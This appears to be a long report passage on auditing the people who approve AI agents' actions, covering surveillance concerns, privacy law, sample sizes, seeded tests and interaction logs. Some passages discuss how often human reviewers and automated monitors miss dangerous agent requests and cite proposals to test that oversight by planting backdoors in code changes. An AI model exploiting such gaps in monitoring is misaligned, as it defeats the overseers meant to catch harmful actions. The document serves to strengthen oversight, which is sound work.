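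Some careless reviewers will escape punishment under this rule because only an observer saw what they did. The company loses little if, without the promise, reviewers would have hidden their shortcuts from the observer. But people sometimes take shortcuts even when they know about a camera, or forget that one is there. The Federal Railroad Administration describes an engineer who covered the cameras in the cab of a moving freight train and then appeared to play a game on an electronic device, unaware of another camera on the ceiling. Under a full guarantee, a company that found this on an audit recording could not discipline the engineer for it.

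A company can act on what it learns without punishing anyone. If an audit shows that reviewers approve unfamiliar scripts without opening them, the company can display the script inside the request, run such scripts in a sandbox, or require a second approval regardless of who the reviewer is. These measures also protect against careless reviewers whom the company has promised not to identify.

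## When an audit becomes workplace surveillance

An audit can become surveillance even if the employer keeps a promise not to punish reviewers for what observers record. The employer can still use the recordings to decide whom to lay off or to train an AI model, or keep them in case it finds another use later.

An audit of a process collects limited evidence to answer a question about how people do the work, such as how often reviewers open an unfamiliar script before approving it. Surveillance of workers collects information about particular people so that an employer can judge or direct them, now or later. Six features separate the two:

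| | Audit of approvals | Surveillance of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | a question written down beforehand | assessing individuals, or nothing definite |
| Coverage | a sample of requests | everything on the screen |
| Duration | ends on a date set in advance | no end date |
| Who sees the data | observers and coders outside line management | managers |
| Storage | until the coders have finished | as long as the data might be useful |
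| Reuse | none without a new agreement | whatever the employer decides |

A single feature, such as duration, rarely determines whether an audit is surveillance. A dispenser on a hospital ward may count every use of disinfectant for years, but this doesn't monitor individuals if the device cannot identify who used it. A manager who records five reviewers for just one week to decide which one to dismiss is carrying out surveillance.

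Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at the survey software company Qualtrics, makes a simpler distinction in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026). He says "listening" is disclosed and aggregated, while monitoring is often secret and punitive. Qualtrics sells tools for listening, so it benefits from the distinction. Disclosure and aggregation are useful tests, but they don't address how much a company records or what it stores. A company could openly record every screen all year, publish only averages and still hold a file on every employee.

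### Borderline cases

Suppose a company records the screens of consenting reviewers for one week, has coders examine a random sample of approvals, and then deletes the video. This is an audit, provided that the reviewers are free to refuse. Someone whose manager asks in person may not feel free to. The video may also show a colleague's message about an illness, and the reviewer cannot consent on the colleague's behalf.

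The case for permanently recording reviewers "in case something happens" is stronger than critics usually admit, because short audits will probably miss rare mistakes. If a company's reviewers approve one disastrous command every two years, a randomly chosen week has only about a 1% chance of including it. But unless the company deletes old recordings, it will also collect two years of everything else its reviewers do, which amounts to a general file on its staff. Cockpit voice recorders record over old sound, and a screen recorder could similarly overwrite each day's video unless there had been an incident. Managers could then look back only a day, though reviewers would still be recorded all the time.

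Sampling does not make an audit less intrusive if the samples cover the whole day. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) describes a New Jersey lawsuit over software that allegedly photographed a remote employee through her webcam about 160 times a day, or once every three minutes of an eight-hour shift. Although the software recorded only moments, she could never know that she was unobserved.

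A detailed log can amount to a recording of a work session. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four EU countries against Scale AI, whose platform Outlier pays freelancers to write prompts and rank AI models' answers. More than 900,000 people work on the platform, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers monitor them and that the platform records keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, adds that researchers could turn the resulting file into a video of a whole work session.

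Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. It said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). No regulator has found wrongdoing. Even so, a company that promises reviewers "logs only, no video" should check whether anyone could turn its logs into video.

An auditor can use eye tracking to study a single approval, for example by checking whether the reviewer ever looked at an unfamiliar address. If software turns the same readings into an attention score for each reviewer, the audit becomes an assessment of people. The score is also a poor way to assess them, since people can look straight at something without noticing it.

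Few employers could pay people to watch every hour of video, so reviews used to cover only a small share of recordings. AI models remove much of that limit. Co-op Legal Services in Britain uses AI to grade staff calls against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026). A company that uses a model to classify the actions in its approval recordings could easily extend the audit from 400 requests to all of them, so it needs to set the sample size in writing beforehand.

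### Recordings as training data for AI

In April 2026, Meta told employees in the United States that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take some screenshots, Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, was meant to train AI agents to use computers. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, expected agents to take over most of the work, leaving staff to "direct, review and help them improve", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews and that it had safeguards for sensitive content.

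Employees could not opt out at first. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared it would help build their replacements. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. Later that month it suspended the programme after an engineer discovered people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. Two months later the programme was still suspended, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned.

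In July, 26 Meta employees sued the company over its 2026 layoffs. They allege that Meta scored their productivity from their keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, and used the scores to choose whom to lay off. *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* (Mion, 2026) reports their claim that the layoffs disproportionately affected people with disabilities and those who had taken medical or parental leave. Meta replied that such decisions are "made by people" (Tilo, 2026, *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*). A federal judge declined to halt the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case.

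The lawsuit does not prove that Meta broke its promise about the training data, because the alleged scores might have come from other systems, or the employees might be wrong about them. But an employee whose computer runs several recorders can hardly check which one supplied a score in a personnel file. Employees therefore have little reason to rely on a promise about one recorder unless someone independent can inspect them all.

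Recordings of approvals would be attractive training data, because they pair each request with what the reviewer looked at and how the reviewer answered. Phu and colleagues built their video-labelling system partly to help assistants anticipate what a person will do next. On the coding videos, a simple statistical model trained on the first part of each recording predicted 76% of the later actions, but coding is easy to predict because it consists of a few repetitive actions. Across all the videos, the model was right 48.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% for always guessing the most common action. The model is far from able to do a reviewer's job, though larger models trained on many more recordings might do much better.

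An AI reviewer trained on ordinary approvals could also learn to repeat people's mistakes. A model that learned to imitate Anthropic's testers, for example, would approve most of the dangerous commands. To avoid this, a company would need experts to label the requests again. It could openly ask and pay them to do this, without using the audit video.

### What monitoring does to people and their work

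The research on electronic monitoring gives employers little reason to expect better work from watching everyone. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*, combined 70 independent samples. They report average correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

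| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working slowly | 0.09 |

These effects are small. If half of a workforce were monitored and stress followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. One person might not notice the difference, but it could matter across a large company.

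*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022), which covers 94 samples and 23,461 people, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively, but monitoring was associated with more stress whatever form it took. Reviewers may therefore think an employer is fairer if it explains its audit well, but feel no less stressed.

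Observation had a larger effect in the hospital studies, where staff cleaned their hands much more often when an observer was present. This may be because cleaning one's hands is a single visible act, while the two meta-analyses cover performance in many kinds of work. Monitoring could make reviewers open more files without improving their decisions. An average near zero can also result from improvements in some jobs and losses in others. Neither meta-analysis is about people who approve the actions of AI agents.

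Much of this research is also about monitoring that employers use to manage individual workers. A week of anonymous recording might cause less stress than a permanent productivity score, or it might cause more if reviewers are not used to being recorded. A company could find out by asking reviewers about stress before, during and after the audit.

### European law on recording screens

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to screen recordings of identifiable people. It requires an employer to have a specific purpose and a legal basis, to collect no more than that purpose requires, to tell people what it collects, and to delete the data when it no longer needs them. If the risk to people is high, the employer must complete a data protection impact assessment before recording.

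Consent is usually a weak legal basis at work. The European data protection authorities doubt that employees can refuse freely, and accept their consent only where refusing has no bad consequences. Their 2020 guidelines give the example of a film crew in an office, where consent can be valid if employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming. Similarly, reviewers who decline a recorded week could keep working as usual without being recorded.

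An employer can instead rely on its "legitimate interests". It then has to show that it needs the recording and that the reviewers' interests do not outweigh its own. If an observer filling in a form could answer the same question, the employer will find it hard to justify video. It can still let reviewers decline to be recorded, as good practice.

In the most relevant case, France's regulator, the CNIL, fined a real estate company €40,000 on 19 December 2024. According to Enforcement Tracker, the company's software regularly took screenshots of home workers' computers and recorded inactivity when someone hadn't touched the keyboard or mouse for 3 to 15 minutes. It also counted the time people spent on websites the company classed as productive or unproductive. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the CNIL considered this a breach of the rule against collecting more data than necessary.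 The company had also continuously filmed staff in its offices, with sound.

According to HR Policy Global's *GDPR*, the company argued that the measures had lasted only 11 weeks and that it had told employees about the software orally. The CNIL found that the company had used the software from September 2021 to October 2022 (Arthur Cox, 2025), had not informed employees adequately, and had not carried out the required impact assessment. The CNIL kept the fine low because the company was small (Lewis Silkin, 2025).

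An approval audit differs from this case in its purpose and in how much it records. But a company that took screenshots every few minutes for months to check how attentive its reviewers were would be doing nearly the same thing. Even a careful one-week audit needs written information for reviewers, secure storage and at least a documented decision on whether it requires an impact assessment.

In January 2024, the CNIL announced a much larger fine, €32 million, against Amazon's French warehouse business for a system that tracked inactivity and scanning speed. Amazon disagreed with the decision. Brussels Signal (2024) quotes the regulator as saying that it was excessive to keep all the data on all employees and temporary workers for 31 days. A month is not always too long to keep a small sample, since coders may need that time to finish it.

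Under the GDPR, an employer also needs fresh consent or a specific law to use data for a new purpose, unless that purpose is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends partly on how closely the purposes are connected, what people could expect and how the new use would affect them. A company that told reviewers it was recording them only to study the approval process would find it hard to defend using the recording to appraise them or to build a system to replace them.

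### Hidden observation

Secretly watching a reviewer's screen would reduce reactivity, but European law rarely permits it. In France, employers must consult the works council (elected staff representatives) and inform staff before monitoring them. Flichy Grangé's *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine* (2025) describes a company that used hidden cameras to detect theft. French law allows limited exceptions to the duty to inform staff, but the company could not show that its system was temporary and proportionate.

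The European Court of Human Rights accepted hidden cameras in *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019). A supermarket had filmed its checkouts for ten days because large amounts of stock were disappearing. The court gave weight to the reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and to the short period of filming. An audit of how often people open files starts without such suspicion, so the judgment gives it little support.

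Visible cameras do not make every use of the footage lawful. Spain's Supreme Court has confirmed that employers can potentially use footage from visible, signposted cameras as evidence of a flagrant and serious unlawful act, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). That case involved theft, and approving a script without opening it would probably not qualify.

### Works councils and the AI Act

Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement, or a decision by a conciliation board, before it introduces technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An interaction log that lists approvals by name can therefore fall under the rule, even if the company installed the agent only to write code.

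Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice and eye movements, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, for example, schools may track where students look during an online exam if the software infers no emotion, but they may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. By analogy, the ban probably doesn't cover software that records whether a reviewer looked at an address, but it may well cover software that scores how interested or attentive the reviewer seems.

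Software that infers emotion from the words in a chat message is generally outside the ban, because the words are not biometric data. It still has to comply with the GDPR. The AI Act also classes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, but the duties for those systems do not start until December 2027.

For people who find work through online platforms, a separate EU directive bars automated monitoring from processing data on their emotional state or private conversations. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

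Regulators enforce these rules less than the wording suggests. Most European data protection authorities do not treat workplaces as a priority. The CNIL, one of the more active, issued only 87 sanctions on all subjects in 2024, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures*. A reviewer who suspects misuse will usually get help sooner from a works council than from a regulator.

### British and American rules

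Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR. In 2023 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on monitoring workers that covers screen capture, video and sound. The office advises employers to choose the least intrusive method that works, to consult workers, and to monitor covertly only in exceptional circumstances. It also notes that people expect more privacy at home. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people a statutory right to complain directly to the organisation that holds their data, a change that Baker McKenzie says employers need to prepare for.

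American federal law is far more permissive. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a legal scholar at Yale, told Reuters that it places essentially no limit on workplace surveillance, according to Aesop Academy (2026). Federal law does restrict the interception of communications, but employers can generally avoid the restriction by obtaining consent. Labour law also forbids spying on union organising.

New York, Connecticut and Delaware go further by requiring employers to give notice of electronic monitoring, and California gives employees of larger companies rights over their personal data, including a right to know what the company collects. Reviewers learn from the notice that they are being recorded, but the notice laws do not limit how long the company keeps the video or how else it uses it. *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses’ Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* (Arria, 2026) reported that state legislatures were considering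 further restrictions that year.

Most of the differences between an audit and surveillance depend on what an American company chooses to do or agrees to by contract. A written agreement may protect reviewers more than any statute, at least where a court or arbitrator will enforce it.

### The case for each side

The workers' best argument is about what an employer could do with the recordings later. A manager may want to improve approval requests, but that manager can leave, the company can change hands, and the recordings will remain. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, an organisation that supports workers, says that employers can now assemble "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict their behaviour. She adds that intrusive methods often start with those who have the least power to refuse (Bussewitz, 2026, *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*).

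Monitoring software can also send workers' data outside the company. Bussewitz cites an investigation by three American universities that found some common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other data with hundreds of outside firms without clearly disclosing that they did so. An audit that uses commercial monitoring software could expose reviewers' data in the same way, even if their employer kept all its promises.

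The workers can also argue that measurements meant to protect quality may damage it. In one of Bussewitz's examples, managers tracked the number and length of a pharmacist's appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients. An approval audit produces similar figures. A manager who learns that one reviewer takes 40 seconds per request and another takes 10 may consider the slower reviewer unproductive, although that reviewer might be the only one reading the scripts.

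The employer's best argument for observing reviewers is that observation helps protect the people an agent could harm, such as customers whose records an agent might delete without their consent. A company that tells customers a person approves every risky action is making a safety claim, and it should know whether that claim is true. If it isn't allowed to look at how reviewers work, it has to trust a safeguard that failed most of the time in Anthropic's experiment.

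Recordings can also protect reviewers. After an accident, a log that contains only "accept" makes the reviewer look responsible, and the company could easily blame them for a badly designed screen. A video might show that the request hid the dangerous part of the command, or that forty other requests had arrived in the same hour.

Employers have a case for training AI on recordings as well. LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that for agents to help people with everyday computer tasks, "our models need real examples of how people actually use them". If recordings of careful reviewers helped an automated check stop more harmful commands, many people outside the company would benefit.

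The employer's first two arguments justify a limited audit and access to evidence after an accident, but they do not require a permanent archive or scores for individuals. The argument about training supports asking people for recordings, ideally in return for extra pay, but not reusing recordings they agreed to for another purpose. A company that reused them would probably get few honest sessions at its next audit.

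### Design choices that answer the objections

Recording only a sample of hours addresses the objection that reviewers can never work unobserved. Suppose 20 reviewers each work 1,800 hours a year and handle ten requests per eight-hour day. A company could collect 400 approvals by recording 320 randomly chosen hours, less than 1% of the total. But reviewers may be more careful when they can see that the recorder is on. The company could hide the chosen hours by recording all the time and keeping only a random sample, as Canadian railways do with their cab recordings. Reviewers would then behave more naturally, but they would be recorded constantly, which was the original objection. For a first audit, announced hours are easier to defend, and a comparison with the interaction log can show how much they changed reviewers' behaviour.

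**Masking** addresses the objection that recordings capture private matters. Coders need to know that a reviewer was in an unrelated window while a request waited, but they don't need to read what was in it. Software can blur every window except the agent, the code editor and the file browser, while leaving the outlines visible. It should do this before storing the video so that no clear copy exists. Meta's pause button required employees to foresee when something sensitive would appear. Masking can also fail, for example when a password appears in the agent's own window. The company should test it with invented passwords first and give reviewers a way to have a passage erased. It should also avoid recording on personal devices. According to Baker McKenzie, Spain's regulator fined a company that made drivers install, on their own phones, work apps that collected more data than the job required.

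**Deletion dates** address fears about how recordings might be used later, including in ways nobody has thought of yet. The date has to cover copies, backups and still images taken from the video. It also has to fall before any model is trained on the recordings, since deleting a recording does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The company can keep completed observation forms without names, because it needs them to compare audits.

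**Putting worker representatives in charge of access** answers the objection that reviewers have to take the employer's word. The company can encrypt the recordings so that opening one requires a key from the audit team and another from the representatives. A manager who wants to see a video for an appraisal then needs the representatives' agreement. This also guards against accidents like the one at Meta, where access was unintentionally open to the whole company. Without time, some technical help and protection from pressure, representatives will approve access requests automatically, as some reviewers do with commands.

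These choices do little for someone who finds it stressful to be recorded. For that person, it may be better to have a colleague observe and fill in a paper form, because there is then no video to search, leak or use to train a model. The company can't replay the seconds before a click, but it should accept that loss where the form records enough to answer the company's question.

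## What an audit costs and how much it can establish

An audit takes working time, whether a colleague fills in a paper form while observing or someone codes recordings. How much time depends on what the company wants to know. It may want to know how often reviewers carry out the visible steps of a check, such as opening a script before they let an agent run it, or it may want to know their catch rate, the share of harmful requests that they refuse. The company can work out in advance how much observation time it needs to measure the visible steps, but it can hardly measure the catch rate by observation, however much time it spends.

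### How many approvals to watch

The numbers in this example are an illustration. Suppose reviewers open unfamiliar scripts about half the time, and the company wants to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If approvals were independent of each other, it would need

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

approvals, where 1.96 is the number of standard errors that a 95% confidence interval extends on each side. A rate of 50% is the most demanding case. If the true rate were 10%, 139 approvals would be enough.

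Approvals from one session are not independent, because someone who is in a hurry and approves one script without reading it will probably do the same with the next. A trial in rural Bangladesh, *Impact of an Intensive Perinatal Handwashing Promotion Intervention on Maternal Handwashing Behavior*, doubled its planned sample from 80 to 160 women per group to account for this kind of dependence.

The size of the correction is called the design effect. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, a study of Australian general practice, defines it as the variance of an estimate from a clustered sample divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. For sessions of equal length, it works out as

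design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ICC

Here k is the number of approvals per session. The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) is 0 if approvals from the same session are no more alike than approvals from different sessions, and 1 if all approvals within a session are the same. With 20 approvals per session and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the company needs about 1,115 approvals, or 56 sessions.

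The most comparable ICC measurements come from hospitals. *Evaluation of a targeted, theory-informed implementation intervention* reports an ICC of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.19) for whether staff in Australian emergency departments properly screened patients with mild head injuries for amnesia. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for the Brazilian Multicenter Study on Preterm Birth (EMIP)* notes that ICCs for what staff do are generally higher than those for what happens to patients, and tend to exceed 0.07. These figures are for whole institutions. Each session involves only one person, whose habits may be more uniform, so the ICC for approvals could be higher. If it were 0.3, the company would need about 2,575 approvals from 129 sessions.

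An audit can reduce the number of approvals it needs by taking fewer from each session. With five per session and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect falls to 1.4, and 540 approvals from 108 sessions are enough. This works better for recordings, where the coder's work depends mainly on the number of approvals, than for shadowing, where the observer has to arrange and attend twice as many sessions.

### Observer hours

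For the cockpit audit, Klinect and colleagues try to limit each observer to 15 observations to prevent fatigue. At that limit, 56 sessions need four observers. If each session takes three to four hours to write up, as a flight often does, writing up all 56 takes 168 to 224 hours. Training the four observers for five days each adds another 160 hours.

Shadowing takes more observer time when agents ask for permission less often. If each session covers 20 requests and a reviewer gets 20 an hour, 56 sessions take 56 hours. If the reviewer gets ten a day, each session takes two eight-hour days, and the total is 896 hours.

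Writing up an approval may take less time than writing up a flight, because the approval form needs only a few sentences per request. But even simple observations take time. According to *Hand-hygiene compliance by hospital staff and incidence of health-care-associated infections, Finland*, nurses at one hospital needed about four to six working hours per ward every three weeks to observe hand hygiene and report the results. Their target was at least ten observations per ward a month, so a ward that just met it would have spent 35 to 50 minutes on each observation, including the reporting.

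The easiest way to reduce the work is to accept a less precise estimate. For an estimate within 10 percentage points instead of 5, the company needs about 280 approvals from 14 sessions, which one observer can write up in 42 to 56 hours. A company deciding whether to redesign its approval screen rarely needs to distinguish 50% from 55%.

### Why watching cannot measure the catch rate

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the 1,115 approvals in the larger sample would contain about one dangerous request, with a one in three chance of containing none. Whether the reviewer caught that single request would be almost no evidence of whether reviewers would catch the next. To estimate a catch rate of about 50% to within 5 points, observers would have to see at least 385 dangerous requests, which at that rate means watching about 385,000 requests in ordinary work. A company with 20 reviewers who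 each handle ten requests a day would process about 45,000 a year, so it would need more than eight years to produce that many.

The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, but a real one is similar. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's statement that its automated monitors flag one or two in every 1,000 transcripts of its agents' internal work. A flag can be a false alarm, and one transcript can contain many actions, so the share of single actions that are dangerous may be far lower. The share may be higher among requests that reach a person, if software has already approved the harmless ones.

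Observers would also need to know which of the real requests were dangerous. An expert could re-examine them all, but would miss some of the well-hidden dangers that the reviewers missed.

### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the company knows the right answer because it wrote the request, and it can choose how many tests to send. If the company with 20 reviewers sends each of them one test a month, it gets 240 results a year. That is enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 6 percentage points if the results are independent, or about 9 if results from the same reviewer have an intraclass correlation of 0.1.

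American regulators already use such tests. Pistillo and colleagues note that the Transportation Security Administration projects images of weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and that clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose results the tester knows but does not disclose. They propose testing the oversight of AI agents by planting flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the people who check what the monitors flag. Apollo Research has tested monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers.

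Seeded tests can overstate the catch rate if people recognise them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined tests in which undercover staff tried to carry guns or imitation bombs past airport screeners. Local airport officials ran some, and headquarters teams ran others using the same scenarios. Screeners at passenger checkpoints caught more of the local tests than of the headquarters tests in all three half-year periods GAO compared. One screener said colleagues often knew a test was under way because local officials always used the same bag. At another airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint.

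Reviewers can just as easily recognize a seeded approval request, for example if it always appears on Monday morning. They also tell each other about tests. One of the TSA's testing offices runs its tests at several checkpoints at the same time and then leaves, because it can't stop the news from spreading. A company could send the same request to all its reviewers within an hour and then stop using it. Its software must also block the action if somebody approves it.

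Frequent tests also make dangerous requests more common in reviewers' work. If one in 1,000 of 45,000 ordinary requests is dangerous, adding 240 dangerous test requests makes them about six times as common. Reviewers may become more alert as a result, which is welcome as long as the tests continue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists the practice reviewers get as one of the benefits of testing.

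Finding out why reviewers miss things takes more than a catch rate. After each failure, the TSA's testers had to record whether the screener lacked knowledge, lacked skill or had not treated the step as important. For most of the failures that GAO watched, headquarters testers chose the same cause, which they said they had picked by default after ruling out the other two. They had better information about where the screener had failed, because they also recorded the step, such as interpreting the X-ray image. For an approval request, a screen recording can show where the reviewer failed. If the reviewer approved a planted script without opening it, the company has an attention problem or a badly designed screen. If the reviewer read the dangerous line and still approved the script, training or a plainer description is more likely to help.

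### An experiment with known violations

The approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows how much a company can learn when it knows the right answers. They tested each of four approval screens on 20 people and collected 960 decisions in total.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% |
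| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| Those details, the user's restriction and the history in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% |

The fuller screens prevented a few approvals of harmless requests and many more approvals of unsafe ones. Stating the combined effect did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two fullest screens.

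Hossain and colleagues' 960 decisions did not establish whether stating the combined effect reduces unsafe approvals. After allowing for the similarity between one person's answers, they estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. A company would need about 455 unsafe requests per screen, compared with the 120 in their study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the table (32.5% against 24.2%). It would need more if each person answered several requests.

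The rates do not carry over to ordinary work because half of the requests were unsafe and the volunteers came from social media. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. A company can use such an experiment to choose between two screens, but it needs seeded tests in daily work to measure its own catch rate.

### What logs can add

An interaction log covers every session, including those at night and on days when nobody observes. For example, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews in which 400 people judged code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last.

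Yu and colleagues think that habit is the most likely explanation, partly because approval of human-written code fell in the same projects. But they didn't directly measure the quality of the agents' code. If it improved, approving more of it with fewer comments would have been sensible. The typical time between submission and review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the log doesn't record how much of that time anyone spent reading. Recordings of a few dozen early and late reviews could have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

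Logs are accurate about the events they cover. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared a medical records system's log with live observers over 101 patient visits. The log contained every step in the system that the researchers wanted to time, while the observers missed the physician's login in a quarter of the visits. When both recorded a time for a step, the times differed little on average.

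Records that people write about their own work deserve less trust. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers follow nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient encounters. The observers confirmed only 53.2% of the body-system examinations that the physicians recorded, though they may have missed some of the rest. Still, a ticked box labeled "I have read the script" is poor evidence that a reviewer opened it.

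Logs also take work to check and maintain. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* points out that people still have to check whether conclusions from a log match what happens in practice, ideally through direct observation. Doll and Pierce (2022), in *Electronic hand hygiene monitoring systems*, argue that hospitals underestimate what it takes to validate and maintain automatic sensors. A company that relies on a log of opened files would have to repeat its checks whenever an update to the agent or the code editor changed what the log records.

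### When the approval step is not worth auditing

Sometimes an audit costs more than the approvals it examines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a model for deciding how many actions a person should review. If errors don't affect later actions, the company should review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise review none. If unreviewed errors do affect later actions, reviewing only some actions can cost the least. Suppose the expected harm from an unreviewed action is 30% of the cost of a review when all other actions are reviewed, but rises to 75% when none are. Under the model, the company then minimizes its costs by leaving 78% of actions unreviewed.

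The model is not based on data, and it assumes that a review prevents all the harm. If reviewers catch only part of the harm, a review is worthwhile only when the catch rate times the expected harm exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour and each request takes 20 seconds to review, so each review costs 33 cents, and suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful.

| Damage from one harmful action | Saved per request at a 14% catch rate | Saved per request at a 90% catch rate |
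|---|---|---|
| $200 | 3 cents | 18 cents |
| $1,000 | 14 cents | 90 cents |
| $100,000 | $14 | $90 |

Anthropic's testers achieved a rate close to the lower one, and its automated check achieved a rate close to the higher one. For the $200 actions, even a perfect reviewer would save only 20 cents per request, so the company should stop asking people to approve them, and an audit would be a waste.

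For the $1,000 actions, whether the reviews are worthwhile depends on the catch rate, so the company has a reason to measure it, but should do so cheaply. Shadowing 56 two-day sessions would take over 1,200 hours with training and write-up, compared with the 250 hours a year that reviewers spend on the company's 45,000 requests. It would cost more than $70,000, while all the harmful actions together would cause $45,000 of damage. A few months of seeded tests would be better value, and an automated check might be too.

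At $100,000 per harmful action, the expected damage is $4.5 million a year, and the price of the audit hardly matters. Reviews pay for themselves even at a 14% catch rate, but the company would save another $36 per request if it could raise the rate to 50%. That potential saving justifies a lot of observation to find out why reviewers miss harmful actions. Many of the approvals still left to people carry this level of risk, such as changes to systems that serve customers. An audit can also be necessary where the law requires effective human oversight, since the company cannot drop the approval step.

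Removing low-stakes requests may improve the review of high-stakes ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and argues that a person who reviews five requests may catch an attack that they would approve if it were the three-hundredth request. The argument is based on modelling rather than a study of reviewers.

How a company reduces approval requests matters, though. In the study by Yan, one group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, before the simulated day began. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9 but did not reliably reduce total time. The group also blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action. Most of the rules required the agent to ask, and when it asked about actions that went beyond the task, people approved two thirds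 of them. Yan added some participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these results.

### A staged design

A company can combine the methods, using the expensive ones only for questions the cheap ones leave unanswered. A first audit for 20 reviewers and 45,000 requests a year might look like this, though the hours are rough guesses.

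| Method | Coverage | What it measures | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction log | all requests | approval rates, waiting times, opened files | a few days of analysis |
| Shadowing | 6 half-days | what the log and the screen miss, such as advice from a colleague | about 45 hours, plus training |
| Session recordings | 540 approvals from 108 half-days | how often reviewers carry out each visible step | about 110 hours |
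| Seeded tests | one per reviewer per month | the catch rate | a few hours a month |

The estimate for recordings assumes ten minutes per approval, with a second coder reviewing a fifth of the approvals. Using an AI model to find the relevant moments in the recordings could lower the estimate.

The company should begin with the log, because the log alone can show where requests pile up and whether somebody is answering 60 an hour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking approvals per hour and how often reviewers overrule the agent, and setting a maximum load per reviewer. When requests exceed that load, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Yu and colleagues suggest a second check of long unbroken runs of approvals, which are also easy to find in a log. Such a run is a reason to look at the requests and the workload,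 though it doesn't prove carelessness.

Shadowing comes next, before the recordings, because six half-days are enough to discover that the form lacks an item or that reviewers read scripts on a second monitor, but far too few to estimate a rate reliably. The rates come from the recordings, which the company should draw at random from all sessions. If it deliberately records a larger share of the risky requests, it has to give them less weight when it calculates an overall figure.

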